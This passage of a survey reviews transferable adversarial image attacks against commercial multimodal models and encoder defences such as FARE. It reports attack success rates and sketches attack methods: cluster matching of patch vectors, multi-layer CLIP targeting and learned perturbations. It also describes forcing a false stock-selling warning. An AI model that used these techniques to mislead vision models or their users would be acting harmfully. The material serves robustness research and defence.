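| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle therefore applies only to the three OpenAI models, and only under the more lenient score. On GPT-4o, only 82 per cent of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, so at least 13 of the 95 successes fell below that level. The attack usually made the model describe something related to the target, but seldom the whole scene.

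The budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet. The success rate on GPT-4o was 82 per cent at 8/255 and 26 per cent at 4/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 5 per cent at 8/255 and 1 per cent at 4/255.

The o1 model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, but this did not protect it from perturbed images. Li and colleagues suggest that o1 reasons only in text, after an image encoder like GPT-4o's has misread the picture.

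### Newer models and stronger attacks

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran M-Attack on newer models with 1,000 pairs of images and the same budget. They used a stricter threshold for success, a similarity of at least 0.5. M-Attack succeeded on 28.5 per cent of images for GPT-5.5, 30.9 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 53.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The stricter threshold may partly explain why the figures for OpenAI and Google are lower than in 2025. The figure for Claude is higher despite it, so Anthropic's newer model seems easier to fool with this attack than its older ones.

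The new attack by Jia and colleagues adds two main ideas. It groups the encoder's patch vectors into ten clusters and matches the altered image's clusters to similar ones in the target, so that both the local details and the overall picture line up. It also averages over random changes in brightness and colour, as attacks on physical objects average over views. They tested it in August 2026 on five models that were recent at the time. M-Attack-v2, in the first column, is a later version of M-Attack.

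| Model | M-Attack-v2 | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

Small tests of these attacks can be misleading. Against six slightly older commercial models, the new attack averaged 85.5 per cent on 100 image pairs but 75.0 per cent on 1,000. Jia and colleagues had also used 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings, which may explain part of the gap.

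Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, also improved transfer, by targeting several late layers of CLIP encoders at once. Earlier attacks had used only the last layer. The team compared the encoders' internal values with those of two open vision-language models and found that the closest match was sometimes between layers shortly before the last. Using the same three CLIP encoders, their attack averaged 77.1 per cent on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2 per cent for M-Attack. They also found that making the models reason for longer was not a reliable defence and could make the errors worse.

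The newest models tested so far are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 50,400 pairs of images to produce a perturbation directly, which an ordinary gradient-based attack can then refine. On these three models, starting from that perturbation instead of random noise raised the success rate of the strongest attack they tested by 4.4 percentage points. Starting this way also needs less computation. On six open models, attacks succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time with 50 steps from the learned perturbation, compared with 61.6 per cent with 300 steps from random noise. Shahgir and colleagues point out that such perturbations can also be protective, for example by stopping automated programs from solving picture tests meant for people.

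A shared encoder can't fully explain these results, since the companies don't disclose which encoders they use. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attacks that transfer to open models built on several encoder families. The audio attacks in SoundBreak, by contrast, rarely transferred between designs.

Open models also vary widely in how easily they are fooled. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a targeted attack succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time on Granite Vision at larger budgets, but about 2 per cent on Phi-3.5 Vision. Phi's design may be more robust, but this result comes from only one attack.

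How a test scores descriptions can also affect its result. A model describing a picture with traces of two scenes can treat either as the main subject. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) therefore uses four separate questions about each altered image. It tests budgets of 4/255 and below on the open model Qwen3-VL.

Filtering the image before it reaches the model helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tested this on the same six commercial models and 100 pairs, where the attack's success rate was 85.5 per cent without a defence. JPEG compression lowered it to 80.3 per cent, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 per cent. With DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, the rate was 58.7 per cent.

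### Hardening the encoder

A defender can instead apply adversarial training to the encoder, which would protect every model that uses it. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP's image encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photographs to the text for the correct class. But the encoder learns to separate ImageNet's classes and may distort its representations of others. The loss also depends only on the direction of the image's vector. If training changes a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine similarities stay the same, but a language model connected to the encoder receives numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

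Schlarmann and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called FARE, which needs no labels or text. With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for the original one, they minimise the average over images of

max over δ in S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

FARE trains the new encoder to give each perturbed image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. A language model trained with the original encoder can then use the new one without retraining. This training took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

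The table shows LLaVA's scores with each encoder, with the training budget in brackets. The attacks are white-box and use L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about images.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
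| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE preserved more of LLaVA's performance on unperturbed images than TeCoA did, but attacks at 4/255 still lowered LLaVA's caption score by more than half. FARE defended better against attacks meant to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as a false warning to sell stocks. LLaVA produced the chosen sentence in all 150 attempts with its original encoder, even at 2/255, but never with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps.

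Schlarmann and colleagues also used the encoders for zero-shot classification on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The table shows selected results for FARE trained at 4/255. The original encoder's robust accuracy was zero on every dataset at this budget.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used in fine-tuning) | 74.9% | 70.4% | 33.3% |
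| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 99.3% | 96.0% | 74.4% |
| Pet breeds | 93.2% | 87.1% | 50.7% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Flower species | 79.2% | 58.1% | 12.5% |
| Satellite images | 62.6% | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| Average of the 13 other datasets | 73.1% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Some robustness therefore carries over to datasets that were not used in fine-tuning, but the average overstates how much. STL-10 and the pet breeds overlap with ImageNet, which contains many animals and vehicles. On car models and flower species, which differ in small details, the encoder kept only about a fifth of its clean accuracy under attack. The average also includes a two-class set of tissue images, on which FARE scores about 50 per cent with or without an attack, no better than guessing.

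Later papers report further gains. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), which also fine-tunes the encoder without labels, improved LLaVA-style caption scores by up to 7.6 points over earlier hardened encoders at 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training from the start, while CLIP learns from web-scale data, and again when LLaVA learns to answer questions about images. It reports greater robustness than FARE with little or no loss of performance on unaltered images. However, even the 8/255 test allows only half the perturbation used in most of the attacks on commercial models.
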